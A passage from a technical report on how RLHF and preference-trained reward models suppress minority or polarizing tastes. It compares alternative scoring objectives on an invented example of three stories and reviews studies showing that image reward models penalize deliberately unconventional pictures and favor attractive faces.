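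### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described here. In the paper's opening example, 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A policy that maximizes the reward with no penalty gives the first response every time.

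Their main argument is that the starting model affects the result even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, because the final odds are the readers' odds multiplied by the starting odds. Suppose the starting model writes Split once for every 99 times it writes Safe. After training, Split's share is about 0.7%. If tastes were reversed and 60% of readers preferred Split, its share would still be only about 1.5%. Collapse in the strict sense happens when the starting model gives one response almost no probability.

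Xiao and colleagues tested whether such imbalances occur by sampling pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models often assigned one response an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every added word. This makes the result weaker evidence about kinds of story. Any one long experimental story has a tiny probability as an exact sequence of words, but a model can write a vast number of different ones, and their combined probability may be substantial.

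Preference matching, a proposed remedy, drops the comparison with the starting model and rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The policy maximizes the average of r(y) − log π(y), which is highest when each output's probability is proportional to e^r(y). Safe and Split would then appear 60% and 40% of the time, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

The pure version failed on real text because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the method rewarded the model for producing them too. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard training. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the new term to responses that the starting model considers reasonably likely, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward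 model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, but responses became more than twice as long. The restriction is a problem for divisive fiction because a very strange story may fall below the likelihood threshold and lose the protection.

Several later proposals pursue the same aim:

- Slocum and colleagues give the penalty's two jobs separate settings, so that developers can ask for more variety without tying the policy more tightly to the starting model. In theory one setting reproduces the 60 to 40 split exactly, given equal starting odds. In practice quality declined before that point, and a compromise worked best.
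- GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all outputs scoring above a threshold become equally likely. Split would benefit only if its pooled score cleared the threshold.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes rare outcomes more valuable and leads to probabilities proportional to reward.

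All three still take the pooled score as given. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) instead let developers specify what share of outputs each perspective should have, and penalize the policy for departing from that target. They prove that the target changes only these shares, not which outputs the policy favors within each perspective. A perspective with a positive target also keeps a positive share no matter how weak the Kullback-Leibler penalty becomes. With equal targets for Safe and Split and a target penalty of weight 1, the odds would settle at 1.5 to 1 instead of growing without limit. But someone must first identify the divisive style and decide what share it should have, and the method has had only a preliminary test, on questions about cultural values.

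### When the prompt asks for the style

The calculations so far assume that everyone sends the same neutral prompt and receives one default output. A style that disappears from the default output can still be available on request, because both the scores and the starting probabilities depend on the prompt. If a user asks for a script as inept and charming as *Plan 9*, the starting model will write such scripts far more often, and a reward model that takes the request into account may score them above a polished alternative.

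Dierking and colleagues tested whether language models trained toward one side of a cultural difference could still express the other side when explicitly asked. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a difference such as individualism against collectivism. At first, the models reliably followed requests for the other side. As training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the request, including on topics absent from the training data. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words.

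Usually, the models could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Less often, a model recognized the right answer but still gave the other. A little extra training on recognition raised Llama-3.1's success at following requests from near zero to over 90% and largely preserved its default. Part of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and request prompts.

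This training was deliberately one-sided, and choosing between two given answers is much easier than writing an experimental story. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt that users can always get back a lost style by asking for it.

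## Objectives that give more weight to a work's admirers

Developers who want to keep stories like Split can change the score to give more weight to the readers who like a work most. This requires ratings or some other measure of how much each reader likes a work. In the formulas below, *m* is the mean of a work's ratings and *s* is their standard deviation.

### Rewarding the spread

One option is to rank works by their variance, *s*², which rewards disagreement itself. Shock then comes first with 10.3, followed by Split with 8.6 and Safe with 0. Variance doesn't depend on which group likes the work, so Shock's would still be 10.3 if 85 readers loved it and 15 hated it.

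A milder version adds the spread to the mean:

$$m+\lambda s$$

Here λ sets how much weight the spread gets. At λ = 0.5, Split scores 7.9, Safe 6.0 and Shock 4.0. Shock outscores Safe once λ exceeds about 1.14, but it doesn't outscore Split until λ exceeds about 14.8.

More seriously, a story's score can fall when readers like it more. Suppose a revision of Split raises the critics' rating from 4 to 5 and the admirers still give it a 10. The mean rises from 6.4 to 7, but the standard deviation falls from 2.94 to 2.45. With λ = 1.5, the score drops from 10.81 to 10.67, so training a policy on this score would reward it for lowering the critics' rating back to 4.

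The same flaw appears in finance, where investors often subtract variance from the mean payoff to account for risk. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example with four equally likely outcomes. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The second is never worse, yet its mean minus its variance is lower, at 0.56 compared with 1.25.

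Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, work out which measures of spread avoid this. They write about financial losses, but the mathematics also applies to ratings. The spread term must never exceed the distance between the mean and the highest rating. If the audience is large enough, the standard deviation breaks this rule for any positive λ. For example, if 99 readers give a story a 10 and one gives it a 1, the mean is 0.09 below the top rating, while the standard deviation is 0.90. For any λ above about 0.1, the story therefore scores higher than it would if the last reader had also given it a 10.

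### Looking at the top of the ratings

An upper quantile is the rating that only a stated top share of readers reach or exceed. If F(x) is the share of readers who give the work x or less, the quantile at level α is

$$Q_\alpha=\min\{x : F(x)\ge \alpha\}$$

At the 80th percentile (α = 0.8), Split gets 10 and Shock gets 1. At the 90th, both get 10, because Shock's 15 admirers fill the top tenth of the ratings but not the top fifth. Safe gets 6 at every percentile. Lower ratings from critics would not change these figures. If Split's critics gave it a 1 instead of a 4, for example, its standard deviation would rise to 4.41, but its 80th percentile would still be 10.

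Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, propose quantiles as an alternative to the mean for judging medical treatments. One advantage is that a quantile depends only on the order of the ratings, so changing every 10 to a 20 would not change how the options rank. A disadvantage is that two options can tie even though one is at least as good at every percentile and better at some, as Split and Shock do at the 90th. They propose breaking such ties by comparing a second quantile, and here the 80th percentile would rank Split higher.

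The upper-tail average is the mean rating among the most favorable share *q* of readers:

$$T_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1}Q_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

Banks and insurers apply the same formula to their worst losses and call it expected shortfall. Averaged over the top 40% of readers, Safe gets 6 and Split gets 10. Shock gets 4.4, because its top 40 ratings are fifteen 10s and twenty-five 1s. The average changes gradually with the chosen share, whereas Shock's quantile jumps from 1 to 10 at the 85th percentile.

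Developers can also mix the upper-tail average with the mean, so that critics' ratings still count. A higher rating can never lower this mixed score, though it can lower a score that uses the standard deviation. With equal weights on the two averages and the top 40% of readers as the upper tail, Split gets 8.2, Safe 6 and Shock 3.4.

A simpler score is the share of readers whose rating reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 8, the score is 40% for Split, 15% for Shock and 0% for Safe. With a threshold of 6, Safe gets 100%, so the threshold must be high to find works that people love. Even with a threshold of 8, a story that everyone rates 8 beats one that half the readers rate 10 and the rest rate 7.

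Exponential utility uses all the ratings but gives high ones more weight:

$$E_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\,t r_i}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of readers and r_i is reader *i*'s rating. Each extra point multiplies a rating's contribution to the sum by e^t. As *t* approaches 0 the score approaches the mean, and as *t* grows it approaches the highest rating. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar range, from minimum through mean to maximum, for a model's errors on its training data. For small *t*, the score is close to the mean plus *t*/2 times the variance, but raising a rating never lowers the score, while it can lower that approximation.

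| Score | Safe | Split | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6.4 | 2.35 |
| Variance | 0 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 6 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Mean + 1.5 standard deviations | 6 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 80th percentile | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the top 40% | 6 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Share rating it 8 or higher | 0% | 40% | 15% |
| Exponential utility, *t* = 0.2 | 6 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
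| Exponential utility, *t* = 1 | 6 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Only variance ranks Shock above Split in the table. Split's rating is at least as high as Shock's at every percentile, so Shock can't rank higher on any score that depends only on a work's ratings and never falls when a rating rises. Such a score can still rank Shock above Safe if it gives enough weight to the highest ratings. Percentiles above the 85th do this, as do the average of any top share smaller than 27% and exponential utility with *t* above about 0.45.

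### Letting each reader choose

These scores rate one work at a time. A set objective rates several together, on the assumption that each reader takes the one he or she likes best. If r_i(y) is reader *i*'s rating of work *y*, the value of a set S is

$$V(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{y\in S} r_i(y)$$

*Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang, 2014) gives the example of choosing films for a plane's entertainment system. The formula also underlies Chamberlin and Courant's voting rule for electing a parliament, in which each voter is represented by the member they like best.

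With Safe and Split available, 40 readers get a 10 and 60 get a 6, for an average of 7.6. The average is 6.6 with Safe and Shock, and 8.2 with all three stories. Adding Shock to Safe and Split raises the average by 0.6, although Shock's own mean is only 2.35. A story that every reader rated 7 would also raise it by 0.6.

The formula rewards a work for being loved but not for being hated, because readers who dislike it choose another one. As long as Safe is available, it makes no difference whether Split's critics rate it 4 or 1. Shock's contribution comes entirely from its 15 admirers, who would otherwise settle for Safe. If those 15 had been among Split's 40 admirers, Shock would have added nothing. A diversity objective, which rewards outputs for differing from one another, could favor Shock even in that case.

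The calculation therefore requires knowing which ratings came from the same reader. Choosing the works with the best pooled scores is a poor substitute. Lu and Boutilier prove in *Budgeted Social Choice* that choosing the works with the highest Borda counts can give readers as little as half the satisfaction of the best set. In an example from Skowron and colleagues, six people choose three of six items. Adding up everyone's points selects items 1, 2 and 3. Counting only each person's favorite selects items 1, 5 and 6, which gives all six people their first choice.

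Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, but Lu and Boutilier show that a simple procedure, repeatedly adding whichever work raises the total most, has a guaranteed limit on its error and comes very close in practice. In the invented example, it picks Split, then Safe, then Shock.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, show how much variety this kind of objective produces. They consider a user who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30%. A system that maximizes the total expected value of the films on its list recommends only romances. If the user will watch only the best film on a long list, and film values follow an exponential distribution, the best list is 70% romances and 30% action films. If values are spread evenly up to a maximum, the split is about 60% to 40%. If a few films are far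 better than the rest, the list shifts back toward romance, because another romance still has a good chance of beating those already on it.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, apply a related idea to whole language models. Their algorithm builds a small portfolio of models that includes a near-optimal one for every possible weighting of goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. This protects users with unusual priorities, but it would cover a taste for cult films only if the developers had included that taste among the goals.

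All of this assumes that readers can find the work that suits them. If they picked one of the three stories at random, the average rating would be 4.9, lower than the average for Safe alone. If readers find their favorite some of the time and otherwise pick at random, adding Shock to Safe and Split raises the average rating only when they find their favorite more than about 68% of the time. Labels, reviews or a short sample would help them find it more often.

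Sellers face a similar choice between broad and narrow appeal. *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design* (Johnson and Myatt, 2006) finds that profits are often highest when consumers either value a product very similarly or disagree about it strongly, and that strong disagreement suits niche production. *Niche Products, Generic Products, and Consumer Search* (Larson, 2011) studies the same design choice when consumers must search for a product that suits them.

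### Readers and samples

Much recent work on "risk-seeking" training also concentrates on high scores, but those of a policy's best outputs rather than those from a work's most enthusiastic readers. In a table with a row for each reader and a column for each draft, an upper-tail average over readers summarizes each column by its highest ratings. Risk-seeking methods usually start with a single score per column and concentrate on the best columns.

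One such goal is max@k, which Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, define as the expected highest score among k drafts:

$$\text{max@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r(y_1),\ldots,r(y_k)\big)\big]$$

One such objective has been used for programming, where a draft's score is the share of tests it passes and developers can keep the best of many attempts. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, apply exponential utility to a model's answers to mathematics problems. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) describes a method that learns only from the top-scoring fraction of each batch. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes improving the average of a model's worst responses. None of these objectives requires information about how readers differ.

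Objectives that reward the highest score among k drafts need not favor polarizing works. In the pooled model, Safe scores 1.90 and Split 1.58. A policy that writes only Safe reaches 1.90 for every k, and drafts of Split can't raise that maximum. If the score were the mean rating, the policy would do best by writing Split every time, but only because Split has the higher mean.

The max@k objective does favor unpredictable results, which this report earlier called project uncertainty. Suppose one style always produces stories that every reader rates 6, while another produces, with equal probability, a story that everyone rates 9 or one that everyone rates 2. The second style averages only 5.5, but the better of two drafts averages 7.25. Training on max@2 would therefore favor the second style, even though no story in either style divides its readers.

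Manski and Mullahy make the same distinction in economics. A quantile over one person's possible outcomes reflects an attitude to risk, while one over a population reflects an attitude to inequality. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is nearly identical.

A set objective uses both rows and columns, and its result depends on the order of the steps. Safe and Split yield 6.4 if developers average each story's scores over readers and then take the better story, but 7.6 if they take each reader's higher score first and then average. The gain of 1.2 comes from giving different stories to different readers. Max@k cannot measure this gain because it starts from one score per draft.

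### The cost in ratings

Scores that depend on a minority of readers require enough ratings to include that minority. If five randomly chosen readers rate Shock, the chance that none of them is an admirer is 0.85⁵, or 44%. For Split it is 0.6⁵, or 8%. To bring the chance below 5%, developers would need 19 ratings of Shock and six of Split, but an output usually gets only a single comparison.

Small panels also distort the scores. With five raters, the average of the top 40% is the average of the two highest ratings. Split gets its true score of 10 only if the panel includes at least two admirers, which happens 66% of the time, and its average score is 8.8. Shock's score averages 4.2, close to its true 4.4, but varies widely from panel to panel. In 16% of panels, Shock scores 10, above Safe.

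Careless ratings add to the problem. Suppose every reader thinks a story deserves a 1, but each rater has a 5% chance of entering a 10 by mistake. A panel of five then has about a 23% chance of containing at least one mistaken 10. A single mistaken 10 raises the panel's mean from 1 to 2.8, but it raises the average of the two highest ratings from 1 to 5.5. If developers generate many stories and keep those with the highest scores on this second measure, they will also select for rating mistakes.

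A reward model can reduce the number of ratings needed by learning from similar stories, but strong disagreement is hard to predict. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models estimated how far annotators took opposing sides, on an index running up to 1. For items with a true value near 1, the predictions stayed around 0.4. The paper suggests this happened because such items were rare in the training data and because a few stray annotators can inflate the index.

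The shape of the predicted distribution matters as well. Fang and colleagues use a bell curve, whose 90th percentile is always the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. An upper quantile computed this way has the same flaw as *m* + λ*s*. With Split's mean and standard deviation, the bell curve's 90th percentile is 10.17, which is above the top of the scale. If the critics lowered their ratings from 4 to 1, it would rise to 10.25.

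A model that can predict two separate peaks avoids this. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents such a model, and its predicted distributions have several peaks more often when repeated human ratings disagree more. This is encouraging for upper-tail scores, although those scores also depend on the height and position of the top peak.

### One story for an unknown reader

When a chatbot answers a stranger's request with a single story, the reader can't choose among several. If the stranger is equally likely to be any of the hundred readers, the expected rating is the mean, which is highest for Split. A developer who chose stories by their 90th-percentile rating and broke the tie with a coin flip would send Shock half the time, and 85% of the people who received it would give it a 1.

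A set objective gives the same result as the mean here because, when the set has only one story, that story is everyone's favorite. The mean selects Split without giving its admirers extra weight.

More general arguments also support averaging. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) cites a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and the group all judge gambles by their expected value to them, and the group prefers whatever every individual prefers, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that, apart from a constant factor, the expected value is the only score that never falls when the outcome improves and that adds up across independent gambles.

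Quantiles don't add up in this way. Suppose two stories each divide readers as Shock does, and readers' opinions of one are unrelated to their opinions of the other. Each story's 80th percentile is 1, and these sum to 2. But 28% of readers love at least one of the stories, so the 80th percentile of readers' combined ratings is 11. A developer who judged each story separately by its 80th percentile would reject both.

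The mean still depends on how much value each rating represents. A reader may give one work a 6 and forget it within a week, but give another a 10 and remember it for years. The difference between 6 and 10 then matters more than the four-point gap would indicate. Developers can account for this by converting the ratings before averaging them. Exponential utility gives the same ranking as averaging e^(*t*r), and a threshold turns ratings into ones and zeros, so both are compatible with Harsanyi's argument, while quantiles and upper-tail averages are not.

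For Shock to beat Safe on such an average, the step from 1 to 10 would have to be worth more than 6.7 times the step from 1 to 6, but on the raw scale it is worth only 1.8 times as much. One way to estimate the real ratio is to ask readers what they would pay for each story, as Whitfill and Slocum did for chatbot answers.

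## Tests of image reward models on unconventional pictures

Several image reward models are public, so researchers can check how they score unusual pictures. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Position* to support their claim that training image generators toward a general standard of beauty makes them override users who ask for something else. They study pictures that deliberately break with convention through blur, clashing colors, odd scale or negative emotion, and they exclude accidental errors and unsafe content.

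### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They also took 12 aspects of a picture, such as lighting, color and detail, from the VisionReward dataset, whose annotation guidelines define what counts as bad for each. For each caption, they drew two to four aspects at random and had Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, rewrite the caption to ask for the "bad" version of those aspects. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one.

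Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption and was correct if it scored the better-fitting picture higher. The same Qwen model that wrote the requests also judged which picture fitted better, and the researchers dropped ties. Using one model for both tasks is a weakness, but its judgments agreed well with people's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80), and GPT-5-Chat made the same choice 85% of the time.

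| Model | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | No | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS | Yes | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Yes | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.381 | 0.385 |

HPSv3 did worse than a coin flip. It usually gave the conventional picture the higher score, although the caption described the other one.

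For most of the models, the published accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Always choosing the unconventional picture would therefore have been about 90% accurate, nearly as good as CLIP-L. On AUROC, always choosing the same side scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The models rank similarly on AUROC and accuracy, but the gaps between them are smaller on AUROC.

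CLIP-L and BLIP-L measure only how well a picture matches a text. Developers trained models of this kind further on human preferences to make several of the reward models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the preference training, not the difficulty of the captions, caused the errors. This inference is weaker for HPSv3, which is built on Qwen2-VL. The test did not include Qwen2-VL, so it is unclear how much of HPSv3's failure comes from its preference training.

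HPSv3 was also trained for a different task. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) asked its annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together, not just how well the picture matched the text. On ordinary prompts the model does this well. Its ranking of image generators correlated at 0.94 with people's ranking, compared with 0.30 for CLIP. Guo and colleagues accept that such models do what their developers intended, but they object to the goal itself.

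### Generators trained toward general appeal

The same paper compares generators that share an origin. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev, further trained using HPSv2.1 for general appeal and CLIP for matching the prompt. In about 64% of cases, the picture DanceFlux made for the unconventional caption fitted that caption no better than the picture it made for the plain caption.

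The company Krea made Flux Krea by training a raw version of Flux toward its own team's taste. Guo and colleagues scored each generator's two pictures against the plain caption, so a large drop in the HPSv3 score means the generator moved far from conventional appeal when asked. In a separate test, they added "happy", "angry", "fearful" or "sad" to 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to rate how clearly the face in each picture showed the emotion.

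| Generator | Drop in HPSv3 score | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Flux Dev | 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Flux Krea | 4.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 9.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

DanceFlux was better than Flux Dev at happy faces and much worse at the other three. DanceFlux is a further-trained version of Flux Dev, so the comparison is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. Flux Krea differs from Flux Dev in both its starting model and the taste that guided its training, and Guo and colleagues suggest that either could explain its better results.

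The effect also varied between generators. After other developers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, its pictures for unconventional captions became more conventionally attractive. But there was no detectable fall in how often they fitted the caption better than the model's ordinary pictures did (p = 0.57).

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models on emotion. They generated pictures expressing happiness and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They then gave the models a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. This experiment isolates emotion better than the main test does. However, only the negative pictures were edited, so any damage from editing would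 also have lowered their scores.

### Real photographs and paintings

Generated pictures may be poor examples of deliberate ugliness, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from photography websites. An AI agent searched the dataset for photographs with features such as motion blur and film grain, and another model removed those that did not look intentional. That model then wrote two captions for each of the remaining 2,928 photographs, one that mentioned the style and one that described only the content. A generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption.

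HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that mentioned the style, and rated the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average. This is a large gap, since most HPSv3 scores fall between 0 and 15. For photographs imitating the flaws of analog film, the gap was 13.2 points. Style was not the only difference between the two pictures, because one was a photograph and the other was generated from a short description. However, the caption was based on the photograph, which gave the photograph an advantage.

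The last test used about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of rated artworks. Their average HPSv3 score was 5.86. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15. By Ma and colleagues' figures, the paintings' average would put real art tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of generators, between Hunyuan-DiT (8.19) and Stable Diffusion 3 (5.31). Guo and colleagues give the same rank but mistakenly place real art just above Hunyuan-DiT.

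The comparison is also loose because the generators' averages come from a fixed set of prompts, while the paintings' averages come from captions that an AI model wrote. Guo and colleagues checked the captions with BLIP, which gave a match of 0.996 for the correct captions and 0.086 for shuffled ones. They infer that reward models understand the paintings but penalize them for being unusual. The check shows that the captions were accurate and that BLIP could match them to the paintings, but it doesn't show that HPSv3 could do the same.

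### How HPSv3's training data favored agreement

Guo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how annotators and comparisons were chosen. They report that annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists to take part, and that the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. They argue that this design discards disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would show up.

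Ma and colleagues' paper confirms both steps but shows that the second covered less of the data. To qualify, annotators had to agree with the artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair in the main dataset. The training data had five parts:

| Source | Pairs | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons for HPSv3 | 652,000 | Confidence of 0.95 or more |
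| Older HPDv2 dataset | 250,000 | Chosen by a model trained on a hand-picked set |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | Random |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | Random |
| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 | None stated |

The confidence filter therefore applied to about 43% of the pairs. For another 41%, Ma and colleagues mention no selection for agreement at all.

Confidence also differs from the share of annotators who agree. In one of the paper's examples, confidence was 0.98 when eight of nine annotators chose the same picture. Elsewhere the paper gives a threshold of 90% agreement, which eight of nine would just miss. Even if eight of nine is enough, the threshold removes most divided pairs. If readers split 60 to 40, as they do over Safe and Split, at least eight of nine annotators would agree only about 7% of the time.

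Besides removing disagreement, the developers used an automatic aesthetic score to pick the top 10% of real photographs in each category, because they wanted these to mark the top of the quality scale. A deliberately grainy photograph would probably not have made the selection, even if every annotator would have admired it. Ma and colleagues had to train their own aesthetic scorer because an existing public one strongly favored oil paintings. Each of these scorers has its own bias, so other models may not give the LAPIS paintings low scores.

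### Testing for divided taste

Unconventional pictures are not necessarily polarizing. Everyone may mildly dislike a badly lit photograph of a kitchen, while a technically perfect portrait may divide its viewers. Guo and colleagues measured whether a picture fitted a request, but not how much viewers disagreed about it. Their experiments therefore show that some reward models penalize departures from convention, but not whether those models penalize polarizing pictures relative to others that people like equally on average.

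The *LAPIS* dataset could help to show how reward models score polarizing works. Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 0 to 100 for its 11,723 artworks, with an average of 24 annotators per artwork. The dataset identifies each annotator by number, so it provides both the mean and the spread of each work's ratings. Guo and colleagues scored most of these paintings with HPSv3 but did not report how the scores compared with the spread of ratings.

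The missing test would measure whether, among paintings with similar mean ratings, those with a wider spread of ratings get lower reward model scores. The means need to be similar because a painting with a mean near 0 or 100 must have a small spread. The comparison should also be made separately for abstract and figurative works, because otherwise a penalty for abstraction could look like a penalty for disagreement. Maerten and colleagues found that annotators disagreed slightly more about abstract paintings, and that all the paintings with very low averages were abstract and all those with very high averages were figurative.

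A second check could use the fact that annotators rated about 250 pictures in a block. Researchers could estimate each painting's win rate from these ratings and see whether a reward model's scores track it more closely than the mean rating. A third check could use HPSv3, which outputs a standard deviation along with each score. Its developers added the standard deviation to handle uncertain and mistaken labels, but if it also reflects differences in taste, it should be larger for the paintings that divided LAPIS's annotators.

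LAPIS is limited for this purpose because 24 ratings are too few to show reliably whether viewers form two camps, and a standard deviation estimated from them is typically off by about 15%. No annotator rated the same picture twice, so noise would count as disagreement. Maerten and colleagues also removed some provocative images during their first quality check, and these may have been among the most divisive.

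No published study appears to have compared a reward model's scores with the spread of ratings in LAPIS. The closest study is *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026), which tests whether general vision-language models can predict individual ratings. It samples 200 users from LAPIS and 200 from a photograph dataset, gives the models 10 or 100 of each user's ratings, and tests them on 50 more pictures. It evaluates each user separately because a model can look better on pooled results just by learning that some people rate everything higher.

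Experiments by Maerten and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict who will like a painting. Two models that used information about annotators, such as age and interest in art, reached a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the actual ratings when the same annotators appeared in training and testing. For new annotators, the correlation fell to about 0.28. A developer who wanted to find the admirers of a divisive picture would probably need some of their earlier ratings, since personal information alone predicts ratings poorly.

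### Attractive faces

A pooled model can also learn a preference that most people share but that has little to do with picture quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, some by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Afterwards they rated how attractive each face was.

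Even when both photographs were real, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did so under both instructions, but the effect was stronger among those who ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from the choices. Attractive AI faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

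To see whether reward models inherit this preference, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 features at a time. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the neutral caption "a photo of a face". Of the 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49, tied with a pointy nose). Its correlation with ImageReward's scores was 0.30, behind three other features. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge the match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, so asking a narrower question may reduce the bias. CLIP, which has no preference training, showed no such pattern.

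The study also found that generators trained on preferences can override explicit requests for unattractive faces, which fits Guo and colleagues' results. But this is weak evidence about polarizing work, because people agree far more about faces than about art, so these models mostly learned a widely shared taste. The same concern applies to the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images automatically. Researchers often train generators on the images it rates highest. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the predictor on nearly 250,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt. Mannering and colleagues report that, in this audit, the predictor scored images of women higher than images of men.

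### The case for a pleasing default

A developer could reply that blur, noise and poor lighting are usually mistakes, and that most people who type a short prompt want an attractive picture. Ma and colleagues' results support this. When people compared 100 pictures selected with HPSv3 to pictures selected with ImageReward, they preferred HPSv3's 87% of the time. So although HPSv3 did worst of the reward models on unconventional requests, it is a good guide to what people like when they haven't asked for anything unusual.

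Guo and colleagues answer that, of the aspects they tested, only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that artists use even blur on purpose. They accept that a generator may reasonably favor general taste by default, provided that it follows a user who asks for something else. Nano Banana departed furthest from conventional appeal on request, and they say it is also excellent at conventional pictures, which would mean that a generator can please most users and still serve the rest.

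They also claim that a generator that keeps returning polished pictures will gradually shift its users' tastes toward such pictures, but none of their experiments tests this. A simpler problem with a pleasing default is that people who would love a strange picture may never think to ask for one.

### One company's taste

Krea has tried to train generators with a less uniform style. Its published accounts describe its own products and include no independent tests of the claims below. When it released FLUX.1 Krea in July 2025, the company argued, in Guo and colleagues' summary, that popular aesthetic reward models have systematic biases and that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise nobody is happy with. It instead trained the model toward its own team's taste, partly to avoid the typical look of AI images.

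This approach avoids pooling, but it still serves one taste. If only Split's admirers compared the stories in the invented example, Split would beat Safe every time, and a Bradley-Terry model would learn that order. The 15 admirers of Shock would be no better off. A deliberately chosen taste protects a polarizing work only if the people who hold that taste love the work.

The company took a more mixed approach with its next models. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues repeat the complaint that image generators have converged on a few default styles. They avoided selecting most of their training pictures by aesthetic score, since such scores may treat deliberate blur as poor quality. In the later stages of the first training phase, they used quality and aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures. They then trained the model further on a small, hand-picked set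 of highly attractive images.

For the final stage of training, Lee and colleagues tried a vision-language model that compares two pictures and picks the better one, but they returned to a Bradley-Terry reward model for general aesthetics, which they call the main driver of that stage. The Bradley-Terry model offered a better balance of quality and computation because it scores each picture once. For an earlier stage of preference training, the human judgments came from Krea's in-house staff or contractors, who knew the image model's quirks. Lee and colleagues do not say who made the comparisons for the reward model, so it is unclear whether it reflects a single team's taste.

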